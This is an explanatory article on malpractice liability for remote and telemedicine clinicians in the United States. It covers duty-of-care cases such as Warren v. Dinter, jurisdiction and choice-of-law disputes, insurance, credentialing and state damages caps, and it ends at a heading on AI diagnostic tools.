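They spoke for about ten minutes and later disagreed about most of the conversation. Simon said she gave Dinter the symptoms and the abnormal results and asked him to admit Warren. She said he told her there was no need. Dinter said he heard only some of the results, and when Simon asked whether Warren should come in, he answered "to what end?" Both recalled him saying that diabetes was the likely cause. Simon then asked Jan Baldwin, a physician at her own clinic, who agreed that diabetes could explain the white cell count. Simon sent Warren home with medication for diabetes and pain. Three days later, Warren's son found her dead of sepsis from an untreated staph infection.

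The son sued Dinter and the hospital. Two lower courts ruled that Dinter owed Warren no duty because she had never been his patient. A majority of the Minnesota Supreme Court reversed them in *Warren v. Dinter* (2019), holding that Minnesota had never required a physician–patient relationship for such a duty. Under its ruling, a physician acting in a professional capacity owes a duty to a person who will foreseeably rely on the physician's acts and be harmed if the physician is careless.

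The court traced this rule to a 1919 case in which a doctor wrongly told parents that their daughter's scarlet fever was no longer contagious, and the parents caught it. The court had also applied the rule to a lawyer who told a woman that she had no malpractice case. She relied on his advice and so did not look into the claim again until the time limit for suing had passed.

Dinter argued that he had merely given a colleague his reactions as a courtesy. The majority disagreed, taking Simon's version of the call as true because there had not yet been a trial. Simon didn't know Dinter and wasn't asking for ideas, since she already had a diagnosis. She was following the hospital's admissions procedure, and the hospital had chosen Dinter to decide. The majority wrote that its decision "should not be misinterpreted as being about informal advice", and confined its holding to hospitalists making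 admission decisions. The case went back to the district court for trial, according to the Star Tribune's *Minnesota Supreme Court ruling on malpractice causes stir in medical community*.

Justice Anderson dissented, joined by the chief justice. He agreed that foreseeability was the right test but thought that Warren's claim failed it. Dinter had never spoken to Warren and couldn't see her records. Simon had told him that the case was confusing and that Warren's examination was essentially normal. Simon could still have sent Warren to the emergency room, as Baldwin had done the one time a hospitalist turned down a patient of hers. Simon also then consulted Baldwin, and testified that "I had two physicians that changed my mind." Anderson argued that in the earlier cases the professional had usually dealt directly with the person who relied on the advice, whereas Dinter had spoken to a trained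 clinician who had her own duty to the patient.

Simon could have sent Warren to the emergency room, which is a good reason for a jury to put much of the blame on Simon. It is a weaker reason for holding that Dinter owed Warren nothing, because the hospital had arranged these calls so that he would decide whether to admit the patient. The majority noted that both sides' experts accepted a standard of care for hospitalists in this position. Under the dissent's view, Dinter would have had no legal duty to Warren to meet that standard.

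Anderson's warning about later cases is harder to answer, because a colleague who gives free advice in a corridor can also foresee that someone will act on it. The majority excluded such advice from its holding, but the foreseeability rule itself does not exclude it. In *Torts*, a law review note on the case, Miller (2020) argues that the standard is too broad and could end informal consultations.

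### How far apart the states really are

Zacharias and colleagues place 29 states in the majority, which requires a physician–patient relationship. Seven of those, including California and Georgia, recognize only an express relationship, while the other 22 sometimes infer one from what the physician did. In four states (Arizona, Colorado, Minnesota and Mississippi), foreseeable harm can be enough, and another 16 have too little case law to classify. These categories are not firm. The Minnesota Supreme Court's own examples of states that don't always require a relationship included Arizona, but not Colorado or Mississippi. They also included Iowa and Oregon, which the survey places in the majority.

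The rules can lead to the same result. In *Blagden v. McMillin* (2023), the Illinois Appellate Court district that had decided *Reynolds* considered another telephone call about admission. Dennis Blagden had gone to an emergency department with severe neck pain and a swollen elbow. The emergency physician couldn't admit patients, so he phoned the on-call internist, Kenneth Krock, who later had no memory of the call. They went through the test results, agreed that Blagden did not need to stay, and sent him home to see his own doctor the next day. He returned three days later with sepsis and died of an infection near his spine.

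The court still required a doctor-patient relationship, and found that one existed. Krock was on call under a contract, was paid for it, and considered a particular patient's results. Most importantly, only he could decide whether to admit Blagden, which was why the emergency physician had called him. The trial judge had dismissed the claim against Krock because he had given "no direction" and had only confirmed what the other doctor already thought, but the appeal judges did not accept this as a reason to dismiss it.

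In 2018, the Georgia Court of Appeals found no physician-patient relationship where a hospitalist had discussed a patient with the treating doctors and refused to admit him. On those facts, the hospitalist would probably have owed a duty in Minnesota or Illinois. A remote physician who takes admission calls from several states may therefore not know whether a duty exists until a court decides which state's law applies.

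### The argument over informal advice

The judges in *Reynolds* feared that imposing a duty in every such conversation would stifle communication between doctors and so hurt patients. Medical associations made the same argument in *Warren*. The AMA's *More physicians being sued by patients they've never treated* reports that the lower courts in that case had worried that physicians would refuse to take calls. Anderson thought the effect would be both harmful and perverse, because the advice a colleague is most likely to follow would carry the most risk. Patients who can see a family doctor but have few specialists nearby would lose the most.

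On the other side is the patient whom nobody has to compensate. Zacharias and colleagues imagine a general paediatrician who gives a neurologist all the relevant facts and follows the neurologist's advice. The neurologist has missed something that any competent neurologist would have noticed, but a paediatrician would not. The paediatrician was careful and so isn't liable, and the neurologist was careless but owed no duty. They set out who is liable in each combination:

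| Who was careless | Where a relationship is required | Where foreseeable harm is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Both clinicians | Treating clinician only | Both |
| Treating clinician only | Treating clinician | Treating clinician |
| Informal consultant only | Nobody | Informal consultant |
| Neither | Nobody | Nobody |

The second column applies if the informal consultant has no relationship with the patient, and the third applies if a court would extend the foreseeability rule to informal advice. If a court did extend it, a large number of successful suits would still be unlikely, because the patient would have to prove that the consultant's carelessness caused the injury even though another clinician chose to act on the advice.

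There is little evidence on whether informal advice deserves protection, though such advice is common. In a survey reported in 1998, primary care physicians asked for about three informal consultations a week. At one 500-bed hospital in a rural state, the infectious disease specialists gave about 1,000 in a year, roughly 17% of the unit's clinical workload, and billed for none. But in the most recent study that followed such conversations, the information the doctors exchanged was inaccurate or incomplete about half the time, and the advice often differed from that given in a later formal consultation.

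Nobody seems to have compared physicians' willingness to give informal advice across states with different rules, so the chilling effect remains a guess. Zacharias and colleagues would adopt the foreseeability rule until someone shows that it does harm. They also cite a systematic review that found no association between greater malpractice liability and better care. That makes it hard to argue that the rule would make advice safer, so compensating injured patients is the better argument for it.

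Formal telemedicine might replace some informal calls to specialists. A specialist in another state would then be providing a paid service that needs a licence, a registration or a consultation exception, rather than having a conversation that licensing agencies have tended to tolerate.

### Several defendants, one mistake

A patient can sue everyone who contributed to an injury. Warren's son first sued the clinic's owner over the conduct of Simon and Baldwin, and settled. He then sued Dinter, and sued the hospital as Dinter's employer, so the claim against the hospital depended on the claim against Dinter.

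Reading scans remotely can involve even more people. Adam Schaffer, a hospital physician who analyses claims for CRICO, the Harvard medical community's insurer, gives an example in CRICO's *Teleradiology Risks Elevated*. On a Saturday night, an emergency physician orders a chest scan to look for a blood clot. A remote radiologist finds nothing urgent, and the patient goes home. On Monday, the hospital's own radiologist reads the scan again, as many hospitals require, and notices a small lump that needs checking again in six months. Her report goes into the electronic record, but the emergency physician is off shift and may not know that anyone was going to read the scan a second time.

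If the lump is cancer, the patient might blame the remote radiologist for missing it, the hospital radiologist for telling no one, and the hospital for having no system to pass on late findings. The hospital radiologist might argue, like the Illinois internist, that her reading came after the discharge. But the internist had the same results as the emergency doctors, whereas this radiologist saw something nobody else knew about.

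A jury that finds several defendants at fault usually assigns each a percentage of the fault. Suppose the damages are $1 million and the jury puts 60% of the fault on the treating clinician, 30% on the remote consultant and 10% on the hospital for its own procedures. Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share, so the consultant owes $300,000. If the treating clinician has no insurance or money, the patient loses $600,000. Under joint and several liability, the patient can collect the whole $1 million from the consultant, who then has to pursue the others for their shares. Illinois keeps joint and several liability for malpractice. Minnesota generally limits it to defendants who bear more than half of the fault, so the consultant would normally owe only $300,000 there.

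Liability also depends on whether the remote clinician is an employee. Hospitals often buy readings from outside companies, and telehealth companies commonly engage physicians as independent contractors or through a separate physician-owned practice, partly because many states forbid ordinary companies to practise medicine. A business is generally not liable for a contractor's negligence, but apparent agency is an exception. In *Gilbert v. Sycamore Municipal Hospital* (1993), Illinois's highest court held that a hospital can be liable for a contractor if it presents itself as the provider of care, the patient does not know otherwise, and the patient relies on the hospital. A patient who opens a telehealth company's branded app and gets whichever physician is free has a similar argument against the company, unless it made the physician's status clear.

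A telehealth company can also be negligent in its own right, for instance if its intake form leaves out a basic question or its schedule allows too little time for each patient. The physician's contract gives the company little defence against such a claim.

### Insurance, indemnities and credentialing

Insurers pay most of the money in these cases, so a physician working across state lines needs to know what their policy covers. According to *Digital health technology-specific risks for medical malpractice liability*, coverage for digital care is likely to vary considerably between policies and regions. Some policies cover only the states the physician declared to the insurer. A physician in Ohio who starts seeing patients in Indiana by video without telling the insurer may not be covered for those consultations.

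Malpractice policies also commonly exclude care that the physician had no legal authority to give. So even where a missing licence does not prove negligence, the insurer may refuse to pay a patient who proves it by other means. This could happen if a patient crosses into a state where the physician is not licensed before a video call, and neither of them notices. Because some exclusions are narrower than others, physicians can protect themselves by asking the insurer beforehand what is covered and checking where the patient is at the start of each call.

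Many malpractice policies are "claims-made", meaning they cover claims reported while the policy is in force, provided the care took place after an agreed starting date. A radiologist who leaves a remote-reading company in 2026 may face a suit in 2028 over a tumour missed in 2025. The suit may be uninsured unless the company or the radiologist has bought an extension, known as tail cover.

The parties can also shift the cost among themselves with an indemnity clause, in which one promises to cover the other's losses. A remote-reading company might agree to reimburse a hospital for anything it has to pay because of the company's radiologists. The patient is not a party to this agreement and can still sue the hospital, and the promise is worth only as much as the company's assets and insurance. Broad indemnities are risky for individual physicians, who may have to pay personally because malpractice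 policies often exclude liability taken on purely by contract. Informal consultants normally have no contract at all, which is why Anderson, borrowing from a California court, predicted that prudent professionals would stop sharing ideas "without a promise of indemnification".

Hospitals also have to check a physician's training, licence and record, a process called credentialing, before letting that physician treat their patients. They then grant privileges, meaning permission to do particular kinds of work. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older and some disabled people, requires participating hospitals to make these checks. The checks were a heavy burden for a small hospital that used a large remote-reading company, since it had to check dozens of radiologists whom another institution had already checked.

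In 2011 Medicare changed its rules to let the patient's hospital rely on the credentialing and privileging decisions of the distant site, an arrangement often called credentialing by proxy. The hospitals need a written agreement, and it must ensure several things:

- The distant hospital takes part in Medicare. If the distant site is a telemedicine company instead, its checks must meet Medicare's standards for hospitals.
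- The physician holds privileges at the distant site, which supplies a current list of them.
- The physician has a licence that the state of the patient's hospital has issued or recognises.
- The patient's hospital reviews the physician's work and reports back, including every complaint and every adverse event resulting from the remote service.

The change saves paperwork but does not move liability to the distant site, because the patient's hospital still grants the privileges. In many states a patient can sue a hospital for granting them carelessly, a claim that Minnesota's highest court recognised in 2007. A hospital that relied on another institution's checks would presumably argue that federal rules allowed it to, and the patient would ask what it did once complaints arrived. The feedback requirement helps answer that question by creating a record of what each side knew. State law and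 any indemnity the parties negotiated determine who pays if the checks were bad.

### What the claims data show

CRICO's *From Pandemic Necessity to A Primary Mode of Care* (2024) reports the newest overall count of telemedicine malpractice cases. Candello, CRICO's database, holds roughly a third of US malpractice claims. Of its more than 150,000 cases between 2010 and July 2024, fewer than 300 involved telemedicine, or less than 0.2%. Telemedicine here covers remote reading of scans, video visits, consultations and remote monitoring. New telemedicine claims had been falling since 2015, even though the share of office-based physicians using telemedicine rose from 15.4% in 2019 to 86.5% in 2021.

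The number of telehealth malpractice claims depends heavily on how telehealth is defined. The MPL Association's *Data Sharing Project Telemedicine 2014-2018* (2020), from a trade association of malpractice insurers, counts 677 telehealth claims among 33,151, or 2%. Its definition includes telephone calls with doctors, which are an ordinary part of many in-person cases.

The best available figure for the share of claims that allege a missed or wrong diagnosis comes from CRICO's *3 Malpractice Risks of Video Visits*. Of 106 telemedicine claims from 2014 to 2018, 66% were related to diagnosis, 12% to surgical treatment, 11% to medical treatment and 5% to medication. In CRICO's *Did something go right?*, the chief medical officer of The Doctors Company, another insurer, puts the diagnostic share at three-quarters but gives no sample. Both figures are plausible for remote care, where physicians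 mostly talk, look and interpret, but neither reflects the video visits of the pandemic.

Most of the telemedicine claims are not about video visits anyway. Schaffer and his colleagues found 223 telemedicine cases that closed between January 2010 and March 2022, and 135 of them, about 60%, concerned the remote reading of scans. AuntMinnie's *Does teleradiology increase malpractice liability for radiologists?*, from a radiology news site, compares those 135 with 3,474 other radiology cases:

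| | Remote reading | Other radiology |
|---|---|---|
| Patient died | 35.6% | 19.7% |
| Ended in a payment | 58.5% | 40.8% |
| Median payment | $339,230 | $214,063 |
| Communication problem between providers | 25.9% | 12.6% |

The comparison doesn't show that distance doubles the danger, because hospitals use remote radiologists heavily at night and for emergencies, when patients are sicker and a delay does more harm. *Teleradiology risk depends on context* notes that the comparison did not match cases by type of scan, time of day, urgency or subspecialty. Severe outcomes are also more common in radiology claims generally, at 64.2% of cases against 32.3% in other specialties, according to AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs*. The communication figure is perhaps the most useful, because remote radiologists and emergency staff often don't know each other,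 and a hospital can do something about that.

The low overall count shows that the wave of telemedicine suits many people expected had not arrived by mid-2024. It cannot show that remote care is safer than in-person care, because a claims database lacks the number of visits of each type and information on how ill the patients were. Patients with alarming symptoms may also go straight to a hospital, leaving the easier cases for video.

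Some claims may not have been filed yet, because patients often have several years to sue and the period may start only when they discover the mistake. In *Stay vigilant about malpractice risks with telemedicine*, a lawyer named Davis says that plaintiffs' lawyers are also holding back because they do not yet know what these cases are worth and are waiting for others to file first. This explanation is less plausible now than in the first years after the pandemic, but CRICO's 2024 count is too early to rule it out.

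These figures include almost no informal consultations. Doctors seldom record them, so an injured patient may never learn that a second physician gave advice. Where the law requires a doctor-patient relationship, a lawyer who finds out has little reason to sue that physician.

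## Where can a remote clinician be sued, and under which state's law?

A patient can always sue a clinician in the clinician's own state. But an Ohio patient with a claim against a Tennessee physician would usually rather sue in Ohio, because suing in Tennessee means finding a lawyer there, travelling while ill, and asking a Tennessee jury to find against a local doctor. Cross-border malpractice suits therefore often start with a long argument about whether courts in the patient's state can hear them. When the Ninth Circuit ruled for Susan Cox's family in February 2026, the suit was about three years old, and the courts had not yet considered whether her doctor had been careless.

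### Minimum contacts

A court first looks at its state's long-arm statute, which lists the contacts with the state that allow its courts to hear a suit against an out-of-state defendant. In California, and in practice in Washington and Virginia, the statute reaches as far as the federal Constitution allows, so the constitutional test decides jurisdiction. Florida's statute is narrower, and a court there can dismiss a patient's suit without reaching the constitutional test.

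The Constitution requires "minimum contacts" between the defendant and the state, a test from *International Shoe Co. v. Washington* (1945). The clinician must have deliberately taken advantage of the chance to do business there. Foreseeing that a patient might be hurt in the state is not enough, nor is a connection to the state that only the patient created. In *Walden v. Fiore* (2014), two Nevada residents sued an officer in Nevada for seizing their cash at a Georgia airport. The Supreme Court held that the Nevada court lacked jurisdiction because the officer's only link to the state was that the plaintiffs lived there.

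The claim must also relate to those contacts, though they need not have caused the injury. The clinician can still defeat jurisdiction by making a "compelling case" that a suit in that state would be unreasonable. Judges then weigh factors such as the burden of travelling, the location of the witnesses and the state's interest in the dispute.

The test is awkward to apply to medicine. A company that ships shoes to Idaho has plainly chosen to do business there, but a doctor agrees to treat a particular person, who may then travel to any state.

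### Patients who take their treatment home

In *Wright v. Yackley* (1972), the Ninth Circuit held that a patient who had moved from South Dakota to Idaho could not sue her former doctor in Idaho over drugs she said had injured her. He had prescribed them in South Dakota with unlimited refills. Her Idaho pharmacy wanted confirmation, so she wrote to him and he mailed copies of the prescriptions without charge. The court reasoned that any malpractice had happened in South Dakota and that the copies only confirmed what the doctor had already done there.

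The judges feared that careless treatment would otherwise become a "portable tort", which patients could sue over wherever they chose to go. Doctors might respond by giving travellers only "so much aspirin as would get the patient into the next state". The judges also thought a state had a stronger interest in its residents getting treatment while travelling than in protecting them from out-of-state doctors.

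*Wright* was an easy case because the doctor had done only one unpaid favour for a former patient. *Prince v. Urban* (1996), in the California Court of Appeal, was harder. Traci Prince, a Californian with chronic migraines, went to a headache clinic in Chicago in 1991 at the suggestion of a San Diego specialist. After just over two weeks in the clinic's hospital unit, she went home with a month's supply of drugs. She consulted the clinic's doctors repeatedly by telephone, at $10 a call. They had a Chicago pharmacy supply her refills and later phoned prescriptions to a pharmacy in California. She began to hallucinate, and by April 1992 she needed six days of detoxification in hospital.

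The majority called the case close but ruled that she could not sue in California. The clinic had not sought patients there, and the calls were part of treatment that began in Illinois. The judges reasoned that specialists have to follow up with their patients and cannot ethically abandon those who are in another state. They added that Californians would find it harder to get specialist care if follow-up alone exposed doctors to lawsuits in distant states.

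Justice Crosby dissented, objecting to a rule that protected doctors who "elect to practice medicine in California by telephone and mail". The doctors had sold Prince new services while she was in California, so he thought they should have expected to be sued over them there. To address the fear of driving doctors away, he would have let judges send most such cases to the doctor's home state as the more convenient place for a trial. California could then keep the occasional important case, such as one against a quack with a record of attracting desperate patients.

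That phrase now describes a large industry, but *Prince* protects telehealth companies less than it might appear to. The majority excused the telephone calls because they followed in-person treatment. Calls with a patient who has seen the doctor only by video cannot be follow-up to such treatment.

### Clinics that look across the border

Twelve years after *Wright*, the Ninth Circuit reached a different result in *Cubbage v. Merchent* (1984), allowing a suit against a hospital and doctors in rural Arizona to go ahead in California even though all the care had taken place in Arizona. The defendants worked near the border and depended on Californians, who made up more than a quarter of the hospital's patients. They advertised in telephone listings that circulated in California, and California reimbursed them for treating its residents under a public insurance programme.

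*Cox* is a more recent case of the same kind. Susan Cox lived in Albion, Washington, less than 20 miles from Moscow, Idaho, where Gritman Medical Center has its clinics. Gritman had not had a clinic in Washington for 25 years, but it advertised on billboards, radio, television and social media across a region that straddles the border. It also told the public it accepted Washington Medicaid, the state's insurance for people on low incomes. Cox's doctor, Patricia Marciano, practised only in Idaho. Cox could ask for refills by telephone or through an online portal, and at her request the prescriptions went to pharmacies in Pullman, Washington.

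Marciano argued that she had sent the prescriptions to Cox, not to Washington. The judges in *Cox* replied that Washington regulates electronic prescriptions sent to its pharmacies and can fine prescribers who break the rules, so Marciano had made use of the state's law by complying with it. According to the family, Gritman had also relied on Washington's privacy law when it refused to discuss the prescriptions with Cox's worried husband.

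The court named three significant facts: the location of Marciano's practice made it advantageous to take on Washington patients, she had knowingly treated one for years, and she had repeatedly sent that patient's prescriptions to Washington pharmacies. It seems a little harsh to count the prescriptions against her when she was obeying Washington law, but they were only part of the case for making her answer a lawsuit there.

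Marciano revived the warning about portable torts, predicting that doctors would be liable anywhere they had ever sent a prescription. The court called this hyperbole and said that *Wright* still protected doctors who did so only occasionally. It added that clinics wanting to avoid such suits had "an easy solution", which was to make patients fill their prescriptions in Idaho. That would be harder on a patient with spinal pain who lives across the border than on the clinic, and it somewhat resembles the defensive medicine that worried the *Wright* judges. The *Cox* panel saw no evidence that its ruling would discourage the defendants from treating Washington patients.

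### When the diagnosis itself crosses the line

Unlike the patients in these cases, the patient in *Kennedy v. Freeman* (1990) had not met the doctor being sued in person. An Oklahoma physician removed a lesion and sent tissue from it to a doctor in Texas, who measured it wrongly and mailed back the result. The patient received the wrong treatment, and a malignant melanoma spread. The Tenth Circuit, another federal appeals court, held that the patient could sue the Texas doctor in Oklahoma because he had accepted a sample from Oklahoma and sent his diagnosis and bill there, even though he had not advertised for the work.

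The *Prince* majority accepted that *Kennedy* was different because the relationship was "essentially, a mail-order one". It also accepted a decision against a California urologist who had enrolled a Texas woman in an experimental programme and posted the drug to her. She had seen him once in California, but much of the programme took place by post and through her Texas doctor.

Courts disagree more about new advice given remotely after in-person treatment. A Utah surgeon repaired a Montana man's retina and asked the man's wife to phone him weekly with reports. During the second call, the surgeon said the man could return to work. When the man did, his retina tore. In 1978 a federal judge in Montana treated the advice as a new diagnosis delivered in Montana and let the case proceed there. The *Prince* judges thought it artificial to separate the advice from the surgery.

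The most recent state supreme court ruling on the question is the Supreme Court of Virginia's *Carter v. Wake Forest University Baptist Medical Center* (2024). Worth Carter, a Virginian, had a rash that would not heal, and his doctor referred him to Wake Forest in North Carolina. Between June 2016 and March 2017, he had 21 appointments there with four doctors. Between visits, his daughter sent messages and photographs. One doctor looked at the photographs and told her to continue the treatment, and later told her to stop using an olive oil soap. Another wrote that he did not want Carter to see a different dermatologist. A biopsy in February 2017 found skin cancer, and Carter died that April.

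His daughter argued that the doctors had been practising in Virginia through the portal and by text. The court disagreed because she had started every exchange, all the appointments had been in North Carolina, and the Carters had found the doctors through a referral, not advertising. It described the doctors' replies as "incidental to in-person treatment". A lower court had adopted a general rule that follow-up care never gives Virginia courts jurisdiction. The Supreme Court decided the case on its facts and neither adopted nor rejected that rule.

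*Carter* and *Cox* are hard to reconcile on the prescriptions. The North Carolina doctors in *Carter*, like those in *Cox*, knew where the patient lived and sent prescriptions electronically to a pharmacy in his home state at his request. The Virginia court listed this among the facts but drew no conclusion from it, while the Ninth Circuit treated it as central. The clearer difference is that Gritman sought patients from Washington and, on the evidence, Wake Forest had not sought out the Carters.

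Doctors who advise out-of-state doctors by telephone have had some protection from being sued in the other state. In *Mason v. Shelby County Health Care Corp.* (1996), a Mississippi hospital telephoned a trauma doctor in Tennessee four times about an accident victim. One call concerned a drug that allegedly killed the patient. A federal court in Mississippi held that the four calls were not enough to allow a suit in that state.

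In these cases, jurisdiction depends mostly on what the remote clinician provided. If the clinician provided the diagnosis itself, as in *Kennedy*, courts in the patient's state can probably hear the claim. They usually cannot if the clinician was following up care given elsewhere, unless the practice had sought patients in that state. An informal consultant who gives advice by telephone is the least likely to have to defend a suit in the patient's state. A radiologist in Tennessee who reads an Ohio hospital's scans every night under a contract should expect to defend a suit in Ohio, and so should an out-of-state physician who sees new Ohio patients by video. This is an inference from cases about mail, telephone calls and border clinics, because the doctor did not see the patient only by video in any of them.

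A licence in the patient's state makes jurisdiction more likely, because a physician who has applied for permission to practise in Ohio will struggle to argue that they treated an Ohio patient only by chance. But *Cubbage* shows that a court can exercise jurisdiction over a physician who has no licence in the state.

### The Florida case about a medical report

Jennifer Palmer had surgery for cancer in her thigh at Memorial Sloan-Kettering Cancer Center in New York, where she was then living. A later scan showed the cancer had spread into the bone. According to the lawsuit that followed, the surgeon did not see Palmer for another three weeks, then missed further signs and failed to order the necessary tests. Palmer moved back to Florida and continued her treatment in Orlando. She and her husband filed suit in Florida against the hospital, the surgeon and the radiologist. After she died in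 2021, her mother, Janet Thorpe, took over the suit.

In April 2025, Florida's Sixth District Court of Appeal rejected the suit in *Thorpe v. Memorial Sloan-Kettering Cancer Center* under the state's long-arm statute. One provision of the statute covers people whose acts elsewhere injure someone in Florida, if things they "processed, serviced, or manufactured" were in ordinary use in Florida at about the time of the injury. Thorpe argued that the New York doctors had processed their medical reports, which her daughter's Florida doctors then used.

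The court agreed that a report is a "thing", but not that writing one is "processing" it. The dictionaries it consulted define processing as putting something through a set procedure. That describes what software does to a scan better than it describes a doctor writing a letter. Another Florida appeals court had reached the opposite conclusion in *Dean v. Johns* in 2001, so the Sixth District certified the conflict, which allowed the Florida Supreme Court to review the case. Brownlee, one of the three judges, would not have decided what "processed" means. She agreed with her colleagues that Thorpe lost whatever the word meant, because Thorpe had not alleged that the injury happened at about the time the reports were in use in Florida.

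The Florida Supreme Court heard the case on 7 May 2026. The Florida Channel's *5/7/26 Florida Supreme Court Oral Arguments* (2026) describes it as a dispute over how the long-arm statute applies to out-of-state medical records. *NY Med Records Enough For Cancer Suit, Fla. Justices Told* (Minsky, 2026) reports that Thorpe's side argued the records were sufficient for jurisdiction. The court does not appear to have ruled yet. Even if it agrees with Thorpe about "processed", she must still overcome the timing problem and then show minimum contacts, an issue the Sixth District never reached.

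The case may affect telemedicine less than Lowndes' *Can Out-of-State Physicians Be Sued in Florida* implies. The law firm's article, written before the hearing, suggests that the case could reshape the law for physicians who treat patients across state lines. But another provision of the same statute covers wrongful acts committed in Florida, and the state's Supreme Court has already held that a telephone call or message into Florida can be such an act if the claim arises from it. Thorpe could not use this rule because she never alleged that the New York doctors had sent their reports to Florida. A remote radiologist who emails a misread scan to a hospital in Tampa has sent a message into the state, so the rule could apply. Out-of-state clinicians who register with Florida to provide telehealth are even easier to sue there because of the terms of registration.

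The ruling matters more to specialists who treat visitors in person and give them a copy of the file. If Thorpe wins on the statute's wording, the statute could cover these specialists wherever in Florida the file turns up. The file would then have an effect similar to the *Wright* court's "portable tort," and the Constitution would be the specialists' main protection against being sued there.

### Indiana's consent rule

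A court does not need to find minimum contacts if the defendant has consented to its jurisdiction. Indiana uses such consent to avoid most disputes over jurisdiction. Under a 2016 law, out-of-state clinicians could not treat or prescribe for a patient in Indiana by telehealth until they and their employers had filed a certificate with the state's licensing agency. The certificate accepted Indiana's courts and law for any claim arising from the care. Clinicians who ignored the requirement, however, had signed no consent. Since July 2024, clinicians have consented automatically by providing the care.

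Lawsuits against out-of-state drivers offer an old precedent. Because drivers could injure someone and then go home to another state, Massachusetts treated anyone who used its roads as having appointed a state official to receive legal papers on their behalf. The US Supreme Court upheld that law in *Hess v. Pawloski* (1927). It later acknowledged that this consent was a fiction, and that the driver's actions in the state justified the suit.

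If so, Indiana's automatic consent may add little. A physician who knowingly treats a patient in Indianapolis by video could probably be sued there under the minimum-contacts test anyway. The rule would matter more when a patient has crossed into Indiana without telling the doctor, but that is also when the doctor's consent is most fictional and the constitutional objection strongest. The earlier signed certificate, which clinicians could avoid, was easier to defend. In *Mallory v. Norfolk Southern Railway* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a Pennsylvania law under which companies that register to do business there agree to answer lawsuits in its courts. Clinicians cannot avoid the automatic consent that replaced the certificate, but they might successfully challenge it.

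The agreement to Indiana's law is arguably the more useful half, because without it an Indiana court would have to decide whether to apply the law of the clinician's state.

### Two ways of choosing the law

Each state has its own method for deciding which state's law governs an injury, and a federal court uses the method of the state where it sits. The family in *Cox* sued in Washington, so Washington's method will decide whether Idaho law governs the case.

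The older method uses the law of the place of injury, meaning the state where the last event needed for a claim took place. Maryland still follows it. In *Laboratory Corporation of America v. Hood* (2006), a North Carolina laboratory misread a Maryland couple's prenatal test for cystic fibrosis and reported that the foetus was unaffected. Their child was born with the disease. Maryland lets parents sue over such a birth, but North Carolina does not. Maryland's highest court held that Maryland law applied because the couple had suffered their injury there.

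For remote diagnosis, this method normally selects the law of the patient's state, which everyone can work out in advance. It is harder to apply when a disease develops slowly or the patient moves. Palmer was living in New York when her doctors allegedly missed the spread of her cancer and in Florida when it killed her, so lawyers could argue about when, and therefore where, the last necessary event occurred.

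Most states now apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. The test comes from the *Restatement (Second) of Conflict of Laws*, a summary of the law that the American Law Institute published in 1971. Judges consider where the injury happened, where the conduct that caused it happened, where the parties live or do business, and where their relationship was centred. They weigh these against the policies of the states involved. In personal injury cases, they apply the law of the state where the injury happened unless another state has a stronger connection. They can also choose the law separately for each issue, taking the standard of care from one state and the damages cap from another.

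Washington uses this test, but its result in Susan Cox's case is uncertain. She took the drugs and died in Washington, but Marciano saw her and decided what to prescribe in Idaho, and the relationship was arguably centred on the Idaho clinic. The result matters because Idaho caps compensation for pain and suffering at roughly half a million dollars, a figure that rises each year, while Washington's Supreme Court struck down that state's cap in 1989. The Ninth Circuit said in a footnote that Washington's less protective law had "no doubt" contributed to the defendants' choice to operate only in Idaho.

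Video care from a patient's home gives the patient's state a stronger claim. The patient and the injury are both there, and the state's licensing law probably treats the care as happening there too. The clinician's location still gives the clinician's state some claim, but in *Cox* the clinic and years of visits were also in that state.

### What the caps are worth, and who can use them

Damages caps usually distinguish economic losses, such as medical bills and lost earnings, from non-economic ones, such as pain and disability. Indiana caps the total of both. California and Texas cap only the non-economic part in an ordinary injury claim.

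Suppose a physician misses a tumour and the patient survives with serious disabilities. A jury awards $1 million for economic losses and $2 million for non-economic ones, and the court enters judgment in 2026 against that physician alone.

| | Indiana | California | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on damages | $1.8 million in total | $470,000 for non-economic loss | $250,000 for non-economic loss |
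| Patient recovers | $1.8 million | $1.47 million | $1.25 million |
| Early steps for the patient | A medical review panel gives its opinion before the suit goes to court | 90 days' notice before suing | 60 days' notice before suing, then an expert report within 120 days of the defendant's answer |
| Physicians who can use the cap | Those who hold state authorization, prove they have insurance and pay into a state fund | Those with a California licence | Those with a Texas licence |

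The order of the states depends on the injury. If the whole $3 million were for lifelong nursing care, the patient would keep all of it in California and Texas but lose $1.2 million in Indiana. California has a separate limit for wrongful death, $650,000 in 2026, and Texas has an additional cap for death cases that also covers most economic losses. A 2022 reform raises California's limits every year until 2033, after almost half a century at $250,000. Texas has kept its $250,000 limit unchanged since 2003 and has separate limits for hospitals.

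Indiana's scheme is the most elaborate. A physician who qualifies pays no more than $500,000 for an injury, and the state's Patient's Compensation Fund pays the rest up to the cap. The review panel has three health professionals and a non-voting lawyer as chair. The panel's opinion can go to the jury but isn't binding. Missing the deadline for the Texas report normally ends the claim against the physician concerned, whereas a California lawyer who skips the notice risks professional discipline, but the client's case can still proceed.

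A remote physician may not be protected by the damages cap in the patient's state, even when that state's law governs the claim. For its cap, Texas defines a physician as someone licensed in Texas, and California's definition is similar. A licence obtained through the Interstate Medical Licensure Compact is enough. An out-of-state physician who advises a California doctor under the consultation exception acts lawfully but, on the statute's wording, is not covered by the cap. Gritman raised a similar problem in *Cox*, to its own disadvantage, by suggesting that Washington's malpractice statute covers only providers in Washington.

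This gap arises more easily in Indiana. Since 2024, an out-of-state clinician who treats an Indiana patient by telehealth has automatically accepted Indiana law, but does not become a qualified provider without enrolling with the fund. A clinician who has not enrolled gets neither the $500,000 limit nor the review panel, and in the example would owe the full $3 million. Many physicians carry $1 million of coverage per claim, so the patient would have to pursue such a physician personally for the other $2 million, and might have collected more from one who had enrolled.

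A state's rules about notices or expert reports may not apply when a malpractice claim is heard outside that state's courts. Courts generally use their own procedure even when they apply another state's law, so they have to decide whether such a rule is part of the claim or part of the procedure. Federal courts can usually hear a suit between residents of different states if more than $75,000 is at stake. In *Berk v. Choy* (2026), a Florida man sued over treatment he received in Delaware, which requires an expert's affidavit at the start of a malpractice case. The US Supreme Court held that this requirement does not apply in federal court because the federal rules already determine what a plaintiff must provide at that stage.

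Other states' screening rules are now open to the same challenge, but damages caps are not, because they limit what the patient can recover and federal courts treat them as part of state law. A patient treated across state lines who has a strong case but no expert yet may therefore prefer federal court. A physician sued in another state can often move the case to federal court, but should now consider which protections they would lose by doing so.

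## Who is liable when a clinician relies on an AI diagnostic tool?

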